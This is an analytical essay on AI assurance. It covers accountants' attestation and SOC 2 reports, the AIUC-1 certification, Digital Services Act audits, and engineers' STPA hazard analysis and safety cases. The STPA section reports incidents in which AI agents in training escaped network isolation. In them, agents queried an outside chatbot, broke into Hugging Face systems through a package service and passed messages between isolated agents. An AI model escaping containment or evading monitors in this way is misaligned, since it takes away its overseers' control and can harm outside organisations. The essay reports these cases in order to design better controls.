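# Which occupations audit AI, and which should

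## What AI assurance is and how occupations claim work

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating how far people can trust an AI system or the organisation behind it. This definition closely follows the one in the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) uses the same definition and lists some of the practices it covers: audits, pre-launch assessments of a system's likely effects on people, mathematical proofs that software meets its specification, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail as an adversary would.

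An AI audit is a form of assurance in which an auditor examines an AI system or its developer against stated criteria and writes a report. The criteria cause much of the difficulty. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, distinguish compliance audits, which compare conduct with an existing rule, from risk audits, which are open-ended investigations of how a system might go wrong. They argue that compliance audits alone are unlikely to give adequate assurance about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because standards for them were still missing and the same model can serve many purposes. A risk audit can proceed without such standards, but somebody still has to decide which risks to look for, and people tend to look for the ones they were trained to recognise.

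Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, complain that people use "risk assessment", "conformity assessment", "compliance" and "auditing" almost interchangeably. They expect the law to settle the confusion by recognising certain actors as legitimate auditors, so defining these terms is part of how occupations compete for the work.

### What an auditor examines

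Suppose one company trains a language model and another uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. Mökander and colleagues distinguish three things an auditor could examine in this case.

- **The developer's governance.** The auditor looks at how the company makes decisions: who may approve a release, what incentives staff have, how managers handle quality problems.
- **The model.** The auditor tests the trained model before release, reviewing its training data, its performance on benchmarks and its limitations.
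- **The application.** The auditor examines the hiring tool itself, including its legal compliance and its effects on applicants once employers use it.

Governance audits grew out of the auditing of IT departments and software development, model audits out of testing and verification in computer science, and application audits out of the certification of consumer products. Several occupations could therefore apply methods they already had to AI.

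A good result for one object does not carry over to the others. The hiring tool can discriminate even though the underlying model passed its tests, because the second company has adapted the model to a task its developer never examined. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call it an abstraction error when an auditor examines a part and draws a conclusion about the whole. They write about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and point out that such a company can cause harm with a model it has never released, for instance by using it internally.

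### Who pays, and who relies on the report

The company being audited often commissions the audit and pays for it, but most of the people who need the results are outside the company. Brundage and colleagues name users, investors, insurers and policymakers, none of whom can inspect the company's confidential records themselves. They may not see the full report either. Brundage and colleagues would let companies publish a summary or a redacted version while the board, and in some cases a regulator, receives the complete text.

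A law that requires audits, such as New York City's Local Law 144 on AI in employment decisions, creates demand for them but doesn't necessarily change who pays. Non-profit groups also audit companies on their own initiative. An auditor who works without the company's cooperation has no privileged access to source code or design documents, so they have to judge the system largely from its outputs.

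These arrangements are usually labeled first-, second- and third-party, but writers disagree about what the labels mean. In a first-party check, a company examines itself. Groves and colleagues call an auditor a second party if it has a contract with the company it audits, and a third party only if it doesn't. The UK government and Brundage and colleagues also use "third-party" for outside firms that sell their services to the companies they examine. This wider sense is common in policy documents, so a reader can't tell from the label "third-party audit" whether the audited company paid for it.

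Independence is freedom from financial, personal or organisational ties that could bias the auditor's conclusion. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades it on a scale that starts with self-review, then moves to review by a second team under the same managers, then to review by a separate organisation that the auditee pays, and ends with review by an auditor who has enforceable rights of access and is appointed and paid by someone other than the auditee. According to the paper, organisations that the auditee pays carry out most third-party algorithmic audits today.

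Internal auditors can see almost everything, but Mökander and colleagues warn that they may collude with the people they examine, and that managers may ignore findings that threaten the business. Outside auditors face less of that pressure but have much less access. Even an outsider with full access may have to trust the company that the files are authentic. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor takes much of the company's information on trust, and at the highest, the auditor can rule out material deception. In January 2026, they considered the top two levels technically and organisationally out of reach.

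Independence also has a statistical side, which *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* brings out for the case where one AI system audits another. Let the company's own check miss a fault with probability p_A and the auditor's check miss it with probability p_B, and let ρ be the correlation between the two misses. The chance that both miss the fault is

p_A·p_B + ρ·√[p_A(1 − p_A)·p_B(1 − p_B)].

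If two checks each miss one fault in ten and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same fault 1% of the time. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, the figure rises to 5.5%. Two AI systems built on the same model are likely to have the same blind spots, so the second check adds less than it seems to. The same arithmetic applies to human auditors. Two people with the same professional training may overlook the same things even if they have no financial ties to each other, which is a reason to consider which occupations take part in an audit as well as who employs them.

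### A market without a settled occupation

The UK government counted 524 firms in the country's AI assurance market in 2024, with an estimated 12,500 workers. It put their gross value added (roughly, the value of their output minus what they buy in) at £1.01 billion. Third-party firms account for a relatively small part of this.

The government also projects that the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to widespread AI adoption come down. Reaching that size would take growth of about 30% a year for eleven years. The government itself says that the quality of the services is unclear and that firms struggle to find skilled staff and to get information from the companies they assess.

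No one has established what an assurer needs to know, either. The government includes machine learning, law, governance and standards in its list, but admits that the right combination is uncertain. It plans to bring existing bodies together to work towards an assurance profession. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners and experts, who agreed that assurers need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed about how much of each they need and how to apply them. Fifteen interviews cannot describe a whole market, but such disagreement is to be expected when several occupations can each supply part of the skill.

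### Abbott's theory of jurisdiction

The sociologist Andrew Abbott gave an influential account of such contests in *The System of Professions* (1988). He called the link between an occupation and its work "jurisdiction." Jurisdictions depend on one another, because an occupation that takes control of a task usually takes it from somebody else.

An occupation's claim to jurisdiction rests on expertise in diagnosis, inference and treatment. In Abbott's words, the occupation must be able to "classify a problem, reason about it, and take action on it" (quoted in Waring and Martin, 2025, *Muscling in and Making Space*). For an auditor, this means deciding what kind of failure is in question, reasoning from the evidence to a conclusion, and reporting it or recommending a remedy.

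Occupations press their claims in the workplace, before public opinion and in law. Full control is the prize, but there is little of it to go round, and most conflicts end in a limited settlement. Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues (2011), in *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries*, set out Abbott's five kinds. Some of the examples below are theirs and others come from Jappe, Pithan and Heinze (2018), in *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?*

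| Settlement | Terms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subordination | One occupation controls the work and others serve under it | Nurses under doctors |
| Intellectual jurisdiction | One group controls the knowledge and lets others practise | A team writes a protocol; nurses supply medicines under it |
| Division of labour | Occupations of equal standing take interdependent parts | Architects and engineers |
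| Advisory jurisdiction | One occupation may interpret or partly modify another's actions | Clergy interpreting the meaning of an illness |
| Client differentiation | Different groups serve different clients | One group serves large companies, another small ones |

A settlement in law may have little effect on daily work. American lawyers negotiated national agreements with several rival occupations, including one with accountants in 1944. In *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986), Abbott judged that these agreements had little to do with what happened in the workplace.

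Occupations can also enlarge their territory by redefining a problem, a strategy Abbott called "abstraction". *A Disputed Hegemony*, a history of Dutch neurosurgery by Jappe and colleagues, recounts his example of crime. Lawyers classified crimes and sorted offenders by their personal responsibility. Psychiatrists replied that responsibility was a question about the mind, and that they therefore understood the lawyers' categories better than the lawyers did. Once a court accepts that description, diagnosing the offender becomes psychiatric work, and psychiatric treatment becomes a natural response. Occupations can redefine AI failures in a similar way. When a chatbot reveals a customer's personal data, an accountant can classify the event as a missing internal control, a security tester as a vulnerability and a lawyer as a breach of data protection law, and each classification calls for a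 remedy from that person's own field.

According to Terzis and colleagues, the accountants Deloitte and Waterhouse, whose names are still used by two of today's largest audit firms, co-wrote Britain's Regulation of Railways Act 1868. The Act required a form of double-entry accounting in which their firms specialised, and the firms became major railway auditors.

Gains in the workplace tend to be smaller. Waring and Martin studied how geriatricians, doctors who specialise in older patients, sought a role in surgical care at nine British hospitals. Where they succeeded, they did so by showing they could reduce patients' medical risks, and they won work mainly before and after the operation. Surgeons and anaesthetists gave up tasks they valued less and kept their core work. An incumbent in AI auditing could similarly hire technical specialists to run the tests while keeping control of the conclusion.

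Proposals for AI auditing can be read the same way. *Frontier AI Auditing* has contributors from METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models, and from UL Solutions, a product-testing company. These organisations could gain work if companies and governments followed the paper's advice. The advice is a claim before public opinion in Abbott's sense, though it may still be right.

According to a review of Abbott's book, also titled *The system of professions*, his theory can indicate where occupations will clash but offers no formula for predicting which will win. The theory also leaves open whether the winner is the occupation that does the work best.

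### What a clean sample can show

Occupations with little else in common often draw conclusions about cases they did not check from the cases they did. An accountant checks a sample of release approvals, a model evaluator runs a set of prompts, a security tester tries a series of attacks, and none of them finds a failure. How much they can conclude about the remaining cases depends on the size of the sample and how they chose it.

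Let p be the true failure rate and n the number of independent checks. Each check passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n.

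The exact upper bound on the failure rate is about 11% after 25 clean checks and about 1% after 300. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the sample cannot establish that. Twenty-five clean checks are weak evidence because a system that fails one time in twenty would still pass all of them 28% of the time. Even 300 clean checks do not exclude a 1% failure rate, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 clean checks.

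All of this assumes that the checks are independent, that they resemble real use and that the checker recognises every failure. Three hundred prompts may consist of ten rewordings of each of 30 scenarios. If the rewordings of a scenario always pass or fail together, the tester has only 30 independent checks and a bound of nearly 10%. If the checker notices only half of the failures, the bound doubles.

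A mismatch between the tests and real use does more damage, because running more tests of the same kind does not fix it. Suppose that every test prompt is in English, that 2% of real requests are in another language, and that the system fails on all of those. It could pass all 300 English tests, giving a calculated upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, while the true rate is at least 2%. An attacker who discovers the weakness will use that language every time, and the system will fail every time. Results can also mislead if a company runs several batches of tests and publishes only the one with no failures. Brundage and colleagues note that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks if the model, the software around it or users' behaviour changes.

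## Accountants: attesting to controls and claims

Accountants who audit an AI company check whether the company's written claims are true, and rarely assess directly whether its model is safe. A company might claim, for example, that an independent reviewer approves each update's safety tests before the update reaches customers. The accountant looks for evidence for and against that claim, then writes an attestation, which is a formal conclusion, under professional standards, on whether the claim meets stated criteria.

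Accountants think they can apply the procedure to AI because it stays much the same whatever the subject. Carrie Kostelec makes this argument in the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*. She works on AI assurance at the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the national body for certified public accountants. Accountants are using abstraction in Abbott's sense when they treat an AI failure as one more case of an organisation not doing what it claims to do.

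### An attestation engagement, step by step

Suppose a developer released 120 updates to a customer-service chatbot between January and June. The developer's customers want to know how carefully it checks its updates, so it hires an accounting firm.

The developer's managers first state in writing that, before each release, a reviewer who had not worked on the update approved its safety test results. They remain responsible for this claim throughout.

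ISAE 3000, the international standard for this kind of work, requires an accountant's criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "The chatbot is safe" would not meet this requirement, because two competent accountants could look at the same evidence and disagree. An accountant could instead attest that "a reviewer from outside the team signed the test report before release, and every score met the threshold in the release policy", since anyone with the records can check it. This claim is more precise because it concerns records about the chatbot rather than the chatbot itself, but the developer still chooses the threshold.

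The accountant then considers how the claim could be false without anyone noticing. Engineers might skip the review when shipping an urgent fix. A reviewer might have helped to build the update, or somebody might have backdated a signature. The accountant also decides how big an error must be to matter to the people who rely on the report, a threshold auditors call materiality.

The accountant chooses tests based on these risks. They first judge the control's design by asking whether the approval rule would prevent an unreviewed release if everyone followed it. They then test whether staff did follow it. Managers' answers are weak evidence on their own, so the accountant inspects signed reports, watches a review take place and may repeat a check to see whether the result is the same. To find releases that were never approved, the accountant has to start from a complete list of releases, preferably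 one that the deployment software generates automatically, and look for each one's approval. If they instead picked 25 approvals and looked for the matching releases, they would never find a release without an approval.

Suppose the accountants pick 25 of the 120 releases at random and find an approval for each. If 12 releases had skipped the review, the sample would have missed all 12 only about 5% of the time, so they can be fairly confident that the control usually worked. But if only one release skipped the review, the sample would miss it 79% of the time. One missing signature among 120 seldom changes the overall picture in a company's accounts, but the one AI release that skipped review may be the one that causes harm.

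Finally, the accountant writes an opinion. An unmodified opinion means the claim holds in all material respects, and a qualified opinion means it holds except for a stated problem. An adverse opinion means the claim as a whole is wrong. If the developer cannot supply enough evidence, the accountant may decline to give an opinion. A customer who learns only that an accounting firm "examined" the chatbot cannot tell which opinion the firm gave, or whether it gave one.

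### Reasonable and limited assurance

ISAE 3000 provides for two levels of assurance. The AICPA's own attestation standards have an equivalent for each, and accountants also offer a service that gives no assurance. Applied to the chatbot developer, they look like this:

| Level | US name | Work | Typical conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | Examination | Enough testing to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low | In our opinion, the claim is fairly stated in all material respects |
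| Limited assurance | Review | Less testing, often mainly questions and analysis | Nothing came to our attention that suggests the claim is materially wrong |
| None | Agreed-upon procedures | Only the steps that the client and the accountant agreed on | We inspected 25 release records and found 25 approvals |

Neither set of standards defines "reasonable" or "limited" assurance as a percentage. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. A limited-assurance conclusion is harder to interpret, because an accountant who checks less is less likely to find problems. American accountants are not currently allowed to perform a review of internal controls, so they give either reasonable assurance on those controls or none.

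The American rules may soon change. According to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*, the AICPA proposed revisions to its examination and review standards in February 2026 and took comments until the end of June, but had not yet approved a final version.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

SOC 2, short for System and Organization Controls 2, is the attestation report that technology companies most often show their customers. It must cover the security of a service, and the company chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. A type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the accountant's tests and results.

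The "processing integrity" category covers whether a system processes data completely, accurately and on time. This works well for payroll software, where each employee's pay has one correct value, but is harder to apply to an AI system's answers. A model that summarises job applications can produce many acceptable answers and many bad ones, so somebody has to define an error before an accountant can test for it. The American accounting firm Sensiba says in *AI Accuracy* that SOC reports concentrate on IT controls and cannot independently validate a model's accuracy or bias. Sensiba sells agreed-upon procedures to fill this gap, so it has a reason to emphasise the problem, but its description fits the five categories.

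The company also decides where the system begins and ends. If it relies on a supplier, it can leave the supplier's controls out of the report as long as it says so. The seller of a hiring tool could therefore obtain a clean SOC 2 report that excludes the controls of the underlying model's developer. A customer would have to read the system description to learn of the exclusion.

Technology vendors pose a different threat, according to Amy Pawlicki, who leads assurance innovation at the AICPA. She said on a Journal of Accountancy podcast that vendors have entered the market promising "fast and easy" SOC reports, which has raised doubts about the reports' credibility. The podcast also explains that a SOC 2 report is not a certification, because the accountant gives an opinion on one company's controls and does not award a pass mark that means the same thing everywhere.

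The AICPA is revising its SOC 2 criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reported in October that a public consultation had opened, and the Journal of Accountancy gives mid-January as the deadline for comments.

### The accountants' case, and who chooses the question

In July 2025 the AICPA and CPA Canada published a joint paper on AI assurance. CPA Canada's press release, *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025), describes accountants as "uniquely positioned" to close a gap in public trust. The two organizations base this claim mainly on accountants' licensing, independence and due process, each of which addresses a weakness of the unregulated market.

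Licensing gives the public someone to hold responsible, because a state board can revoke the licence of an accountant who signs a careless report. Freelance AI testers need no licence that a board could revoke. A comment letter to the CPPA, California's privacy regulator, explains that a CPA must be independent both in fact and in appearance. An accountant who owns shares in a client fails the appearance test even if their judgement is sound. The rules still allow the most common financial tie, which is that the client pays the accountant's fee.

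Due process means that the AICPA drafts its standards in public and takes comments before adopting them, which is an advantage over a method a start-up devised for itself. But the standards govern how an accountant plans the work, gathers evidence and reports, not which tests a model should pass. Others in Kostelec's profession acknowledge that no comprehensive framework for AI exists.

The client therefore has a large say in what the accountant examines. Danielle Supkis Cheek, a CPA at the accounting software company Caseware, calls this "scope negotiation" in *A new frontier*. The AI vendor first decides which of its own risks it is trying to reduce, and that decision later helps determine the criteria. Some negotiation is sensible because, as Richard Jackson of EY points out in the same article, people need far more precision from an AI system that performs heart surgery than from one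 that books holidays. But a vendor that knows its chatbot treats some customers unfairly can steer the engagement towards data security and receive an accurate, favourable report on that.

Professional standards offer some protection against misleading engagements. Under ISAE 3000, an accountant may accept an engagement only if it has a rational purpose, and the report must identify the criteria used. An accountant should refuse a scope so narrow that it would mislead, but many scopes can suit the client without being misleading. The accountants' independence rules do more to keep their conclusions unbiased than to keep the choice of what to examine unbiased.

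Supkis Cheek expects many narrow criteria for particular industries and technologies to become best practice without American standards. She calls her firm's product an "evaluation report" and avoids the word "assurance" because some places regulate its use.

### What the firms sell

The four largest accounting networks, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, moved into this market in 2025. In June, Kissin (2025) reported in *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* that Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing AI assurance services. PwC was already checking some clients' chatbots for accuracy and bias. Kissin compared the plans with the firms' earlier expansion into environmental and social reporting, and noted that the firms did not want to lose the field to start-ups.

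EY's Pragasen Morgan was more cautious, telling Kissin that neither EY nor its rivals were ready to give complete assurance over an AI model, because a model may change over time and react differently to the same situation. A firm that vouched for a product could also face large claims if the product failed. This liability gives accountants a reason to be careful and to word their conclusions narrowly.

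KPMG announced its own services that September. *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings* (Bramwell, 2025) described them as a way to monitor how AI agents behave. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with some autonomy, such as processing a refund. Accounting Today's *Tech news* lists risk assessments of models, tests of controls and hands-on testing of AI systems among the services, so KPMG does more than inspect documents. PwC now sells an "AI Risk Report" under AICPA standards. PwC's *Building trust in your AI systems* promises evidence that a client designs, deploys and manages its systems to produce consistent, reliable outcomes. That is mostly a claim about how the client manages its systems, which an accountant can test, but a hurried buyer might take it as a claim about the outcomes.

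In 2023 the IDW, which sets auditing standards in Germany, issued PS 861, a standard for auditing AI systems. It covers ethical and legal requirements, traceability, IT security and performance, a wider range than SOC 2. The journalist Christopher Alkan reports that about 60% of German audit firms now have an AI competence centre, and that auditors increasingly treat a client's AI like any other system of internal control. This approach is convenient for the profession because it requires the fewest new methods.

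Alkan also cites a Grant Thornton survey of nearly 1,000 senior American business leaders, about 78% of whom lacked full confidence that their organisation could pass an independent audit of its AI governance within 90 days. Grant Thornton is an accounting firm and would benefit from such audits. The question also measures executives' confidence rather than their organisations' actual controls.

The firms hope the reputations they built in financial auditing will help them sell these services. Deloitte damaged its reputation with a report to the Australian government on an automated system for penalising welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte Australia corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a generative AI model in preparing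 it, and in October 2025 agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee under a contract worth about A$440,000. The government department said that the recommendations had not changed.

This was consultancy work, so it is little evidence of how well the firm's auditors test controls. But it weakens the argument that a client can rely on a large firm's name, because Deloitte's own checks did not catch the errors and an outsider found them by looking up the references.

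### The AICPA and AIUC offering

In October 2026 the AICPA went beyond examining controls and announced a joint service with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents. The partners claimed that it was the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). According to the AICPA's own notice in the Journal of Accountancy, the service is in a pilot phase and is due to launch fully in early 2027, so the partners have yet to show how it performs at scale.

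The service combines SOC 2 and AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for agents, in one engagement led by a CPA, according to Umesh (2026) in *AICPA and CIMA expand Amy Pawlicki’s role to lead global AI*. The accounting firm Schellman lists the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE among those that helped develop the standard. AIUC-1 requires quarterly red teaming and an annual review of operational, legal and technical controls, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Fieldguide, Inc*. The accounting firm Sensiba notes that AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. Frequent revision helps the criteria keep up with new attacks, but certificates issued in different quarters may rest on different requirements.

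An AIUC-1 assessment usually takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. It begins with choosing which agents to include, usually the riskiest. AIUC's staff then gather policies, technical documents and test procedures, identify gaps and help the company close them. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while accredited auditors collect the evidence on controls and write the report. In November 2026 Sensiba (2026) announced that it had become a fully accredited assessor. Organizations other than accounting firms also offer the certification, including BSI, a certification body with its roots in engineering standards (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*).

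AIUC writes the rules, helps companies meet them, tests and certifies the result, and sells insurance on it. An accountant would see a self-review threat, since AIUC assesses safeguards it helped put in place. It also has a commercial interest in issuing certificates, much as credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis had an interest in pleasing the issuers who paid them. AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance creates an opposing incentive, because the company would lose money if it certified agents that went on to fail.

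The reply is somewhat persuasive, but only for losses that AIUC's policies cover. An agent might harm people who never make a claim, or a certified company might not buy insurance from AIUC. Having a licensed accountant lead the engagement would partly help, depending on how the accountant's opinion is worded. The accountant could conclude that AIUC carried out the quarterly tests, or could address the agent's behaviour by concluding that the agent met stated thresholds in them.

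In August 2026, KPMG (2026) announced that aIQ Capture, one of its own AI tools, had received an AIUC-1 certificate after more than 900 technical tests. Some tests checked for hallucinations, which are confident false statements, and others for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that an AI system reads. If the tests had been independent and the tool had passed all 900, its failure rate would be below about one in 300 with 95% confidence. The bound for any one kind of failure would be weaker, since the tests covered several kinds.

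### A test under the EU's Digital Services Act

Audits of large online platforms show how accountants fare when a law requires algorithmic audits. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. The auditor gives an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". An auditor who could not reach a conclusion on some point must explain why.

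The Act does not reserve this work for accountants, but they won much of it. For the first reports, published in late 2024, EY audited Meta's and Google's services and KPMG audited TikTok. X chose FTI Consulting, and the Wikimedia Foundation hired Holistic AI, an AI governance company.

Many of the duties suit an attestation engagement. For example, platforms must give users a way to report illegal content, and an auditor can check that it exists and sample reports to see how the platform handled them. Other duties suit it much less. The largest platforms must "diligently" identify and assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to fundamental rights, democratic processes and public health. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* points out that the law prescribes no method for assessing the algorithms involved and leaves companies wide flexibility.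 An auditor can confirm that a platform wrote an assessment, covered every category of risk and consulted the groups named in the assessment. But the auditor would need evidence about users' lives to judge whether the platform overlooked a serious harm, and the platform's files may not contain it.

The share of duties on which a platform received a positive conclusion is a poor measure of its safety, because a working complaints form would count as much as an adequate assessment of risks to elections.

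Terzis and colleagues feared that researchers' more ambitious methods would disappear as traditional auditors standardised the work, or would be lost to subcontracting and tight deadlines. They wrote before the first reports came out, so they based their prediction on the law, the firms' submissions to consultations and the services the firms advertised. The Act also lets independent researchers apply for access to platform data to study systemic risks, so the auditor's opinion need not be the only external check.

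### Why sound controls do not show that a model is safe

Even if an independent reviewer approved every one of the developer's 120 updates, the reviewers may all have relied on tests that never tried the dangerous request. In that case, the chatbot could be unsafe even though the control worked, the managers' claim was true and the accountant's opinion was correct.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the tests. Let q be the share of updates with a serious flaw, t the chance that the safety tests detect the flaw, and c the chance that staff carry out the review and block an update that fails. If the tests raise no false alarms, the share of released updates with a flaw is

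q(1 − ct) / (1 − qct).

Suppose that 10% of updates have a flaw, the tests detect 60% of flaws, and staff follow the procedure 95% of the time. About 4.6% of released updates are then flawed. Perfect compliance would lower this only to 4.3%, but tests that detected 90% of flaws would lower it to 1.6% with compliance at 95%. An accountant examining the approvals learns how often staff follow the procedure, but very little about how many flaws the tests detect. Controls matter more when staff often ignore them. At 50% compliance, with the original tests, 7.2% of released updates would be flawed. Controls also matter more as the tests improve, because detecting a flaw doesn't keep it out of use if managers can release the model anyway.

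Accountants know this limitation from financial audits, where they are not allowed to rely on controls alone, however good the controls seem. They must also carry out direct checks on every material item in the accounts, for instance by asking a bank to confirm a balance. Auditors call these checks substantive procedures. The equivalent for AI would be to test the model's behaviour, but unlike with a bank balance, no outside party has a record of what the behaviour should have been.

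Better technology helps with only part of the problem. Sebastian Stöckle of KPMG told Alkan that his firm is moving from samples to analyzing entire data populations. With software that matched every release to its approval, the accountant in the example could check all 120 releases, instead of a sample with a 79% chance of missing a single unapproved one. But a model's possible inputs can't all be listed, because users can always type something new, so anyone testing the model still has to choose which inputs to try.

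Accountants usually reply that they do not do this work alone. *A new frontier* explains that licensed CPAs must have people with the necessary subject knowledge on their teams, which for AI includes understanding code, data security and the testing of systems in use. Jackson describes a "two-in-the-box mentality", in which an auditor and an IT professional assess the risks together and plan tests for them. *The trust problem with AI*, from British Columbia's accounting body, CPABC, goes further and calls it naïve to think that CPAs alone will offer these services.

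Accountants can hire specialists to supply technical knowledge they may lack, but the accountant who signs the opinion still has to decide how far to trust the specialist's work. The accountant can check the specialist's qualifications and independence, confirm that the tests took place and compare the report with the raw results. It is harder to notice that the specialist tried the wrong attacks, or that the model behaved well because it recognised a test. If nobody else on the team can judge these things either, the accountant's signature adds little assurance about the report's most important finding.

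## Engineers and certification bodies: hazards, safety cases and conformity

A safety engineer starts from a harm, rather than from a company's claims about itself as an accountant does. The engineer then works backwards, asking what state the system would have to be in for the harm to occur and who could have kept it out of that state. Engineers developed this method for aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors. In AI, they treat the model, the software around it and the people who run it as a single system, so they see an AI failure as a failure to control a hazard.

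Certification bodies such as BSI make a separate claim to AI auditing. They check whether an organisation or product conforms to a published standard, and they can do so without analysing any hazards themselves.

### Hazard analysis with STPA

Many older engineering methods examine how each component of a system might fail. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, designed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find accidents that these methods can miss. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) explains that the state of a system and its surroundings can lead to a loss even when every component works properly.

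*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes STPA in four stages. Suppose a developer is training an AI agent on its own servers, which should have no internet connection.

The analyst first identifies losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders will not accept. One loss here would be damage to another organisation's computers. The analyst then identifies hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. "The agent can reach the internet during training" is a hazard, and nobody has to show that the agent would attack anyone. Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that the agent must not be able to reach the internet during training.

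In the second stage, the analyst maps who or what can give orders and what information comes back. For example, an on-call engineer can stop the training job and gets information about it from a monitoring program. In the third stage, the analyst checks each order for four ways it could be unsafe.

| What goes wrong | Example for the order "stop the training job" |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the order | The agent reaches the internet and the job keeps running |
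| The order itself causes a hazard | Stopping the job also shuts down the monitor, while other copies of the agent keep running |
| The order comes at the wrong time | The engineer stops the job hours after the first alert |
| The order lasts for the wrong time | The job restarts before anyone has closed the gap in the network |

*From Silos to Systems* (2024) adds that a full description of an unsafe control action names the controller, the action, how it goes wrong, the context and the resulting hazard. In the last stage, the analyst works out why each unsafe action might happen. The engineer might stop the job late because the alert looked like a false alarm or because they needed a manager's permission, and each cause needs a different remedy.

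*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports a case of this kind at OpenAI on 20 September 2026. An agent in training exploited a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a system that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This system would have helped little if most of those hours were spent deciding whether to give the order. OpenAI now also stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which removes the wait for a decision but still depends on detection.

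An earlier incident shows why engineers analyse connections as well as components. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them offline and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had used an internal service for fetching software packages to reach the internet and to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated. An engineer who checked only whether the service delivered packages correctly would have missed the problem.

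Evidence that STPA outperforms less formal methods on AI is still thin. Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose early repair would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That estimate is retrospective and concerns the reliability of Google's services. Frontier developers' published practice is minimal, though. Mylius found that their safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards.

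Some STPA constraints are also easier to write than to check. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that safeguards must match or exceed a model's actual capabilities at all times. A developer can check this constraint only if somebody can measure those capabilities.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Once engineers know what could go wrong, they write a safety case to argue that they have dealt with it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and 1992 regulations made them compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations.

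A safety case contains claims, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. For the training run above, the main claim might be that the agent is acceptably unlikely to interfere with outside computers. The argument would be that the agent could do so only over a network, that two independent barriers block access to it, and that a monitor will stop the job if both fail. The evidence might include the barriers' settings, the company's records of its strongest models trying to break out, and timed drills of the emergency stop.

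A good safety case also records reasons it might be wrong, which engineers call defeaters. One defeater here is that the agent may become more capable during training than the models that tested the barriers.

Feakins and colleagues criticise one published AI example for placing evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without an argument connecting the two. If a model fails 500 hacking exercises, somebody still has to explain why the exercises resemble real attacks and why the model would not have done better with other tools.

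They also complain that AI developers tend to write safety cases at the end of development, to justify a release. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence. The paper sketches an alternative for two dangers: a model that only appears to share its developers' goals, and a model that helps someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each danger, it calls for evidence from development, deployment and the period after release. The sketch's evidence comes from published research rather than one real system, so it shows the form of a safety case but is not one that a regulator could accept.

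### Khlaaf's criticism of AI developers

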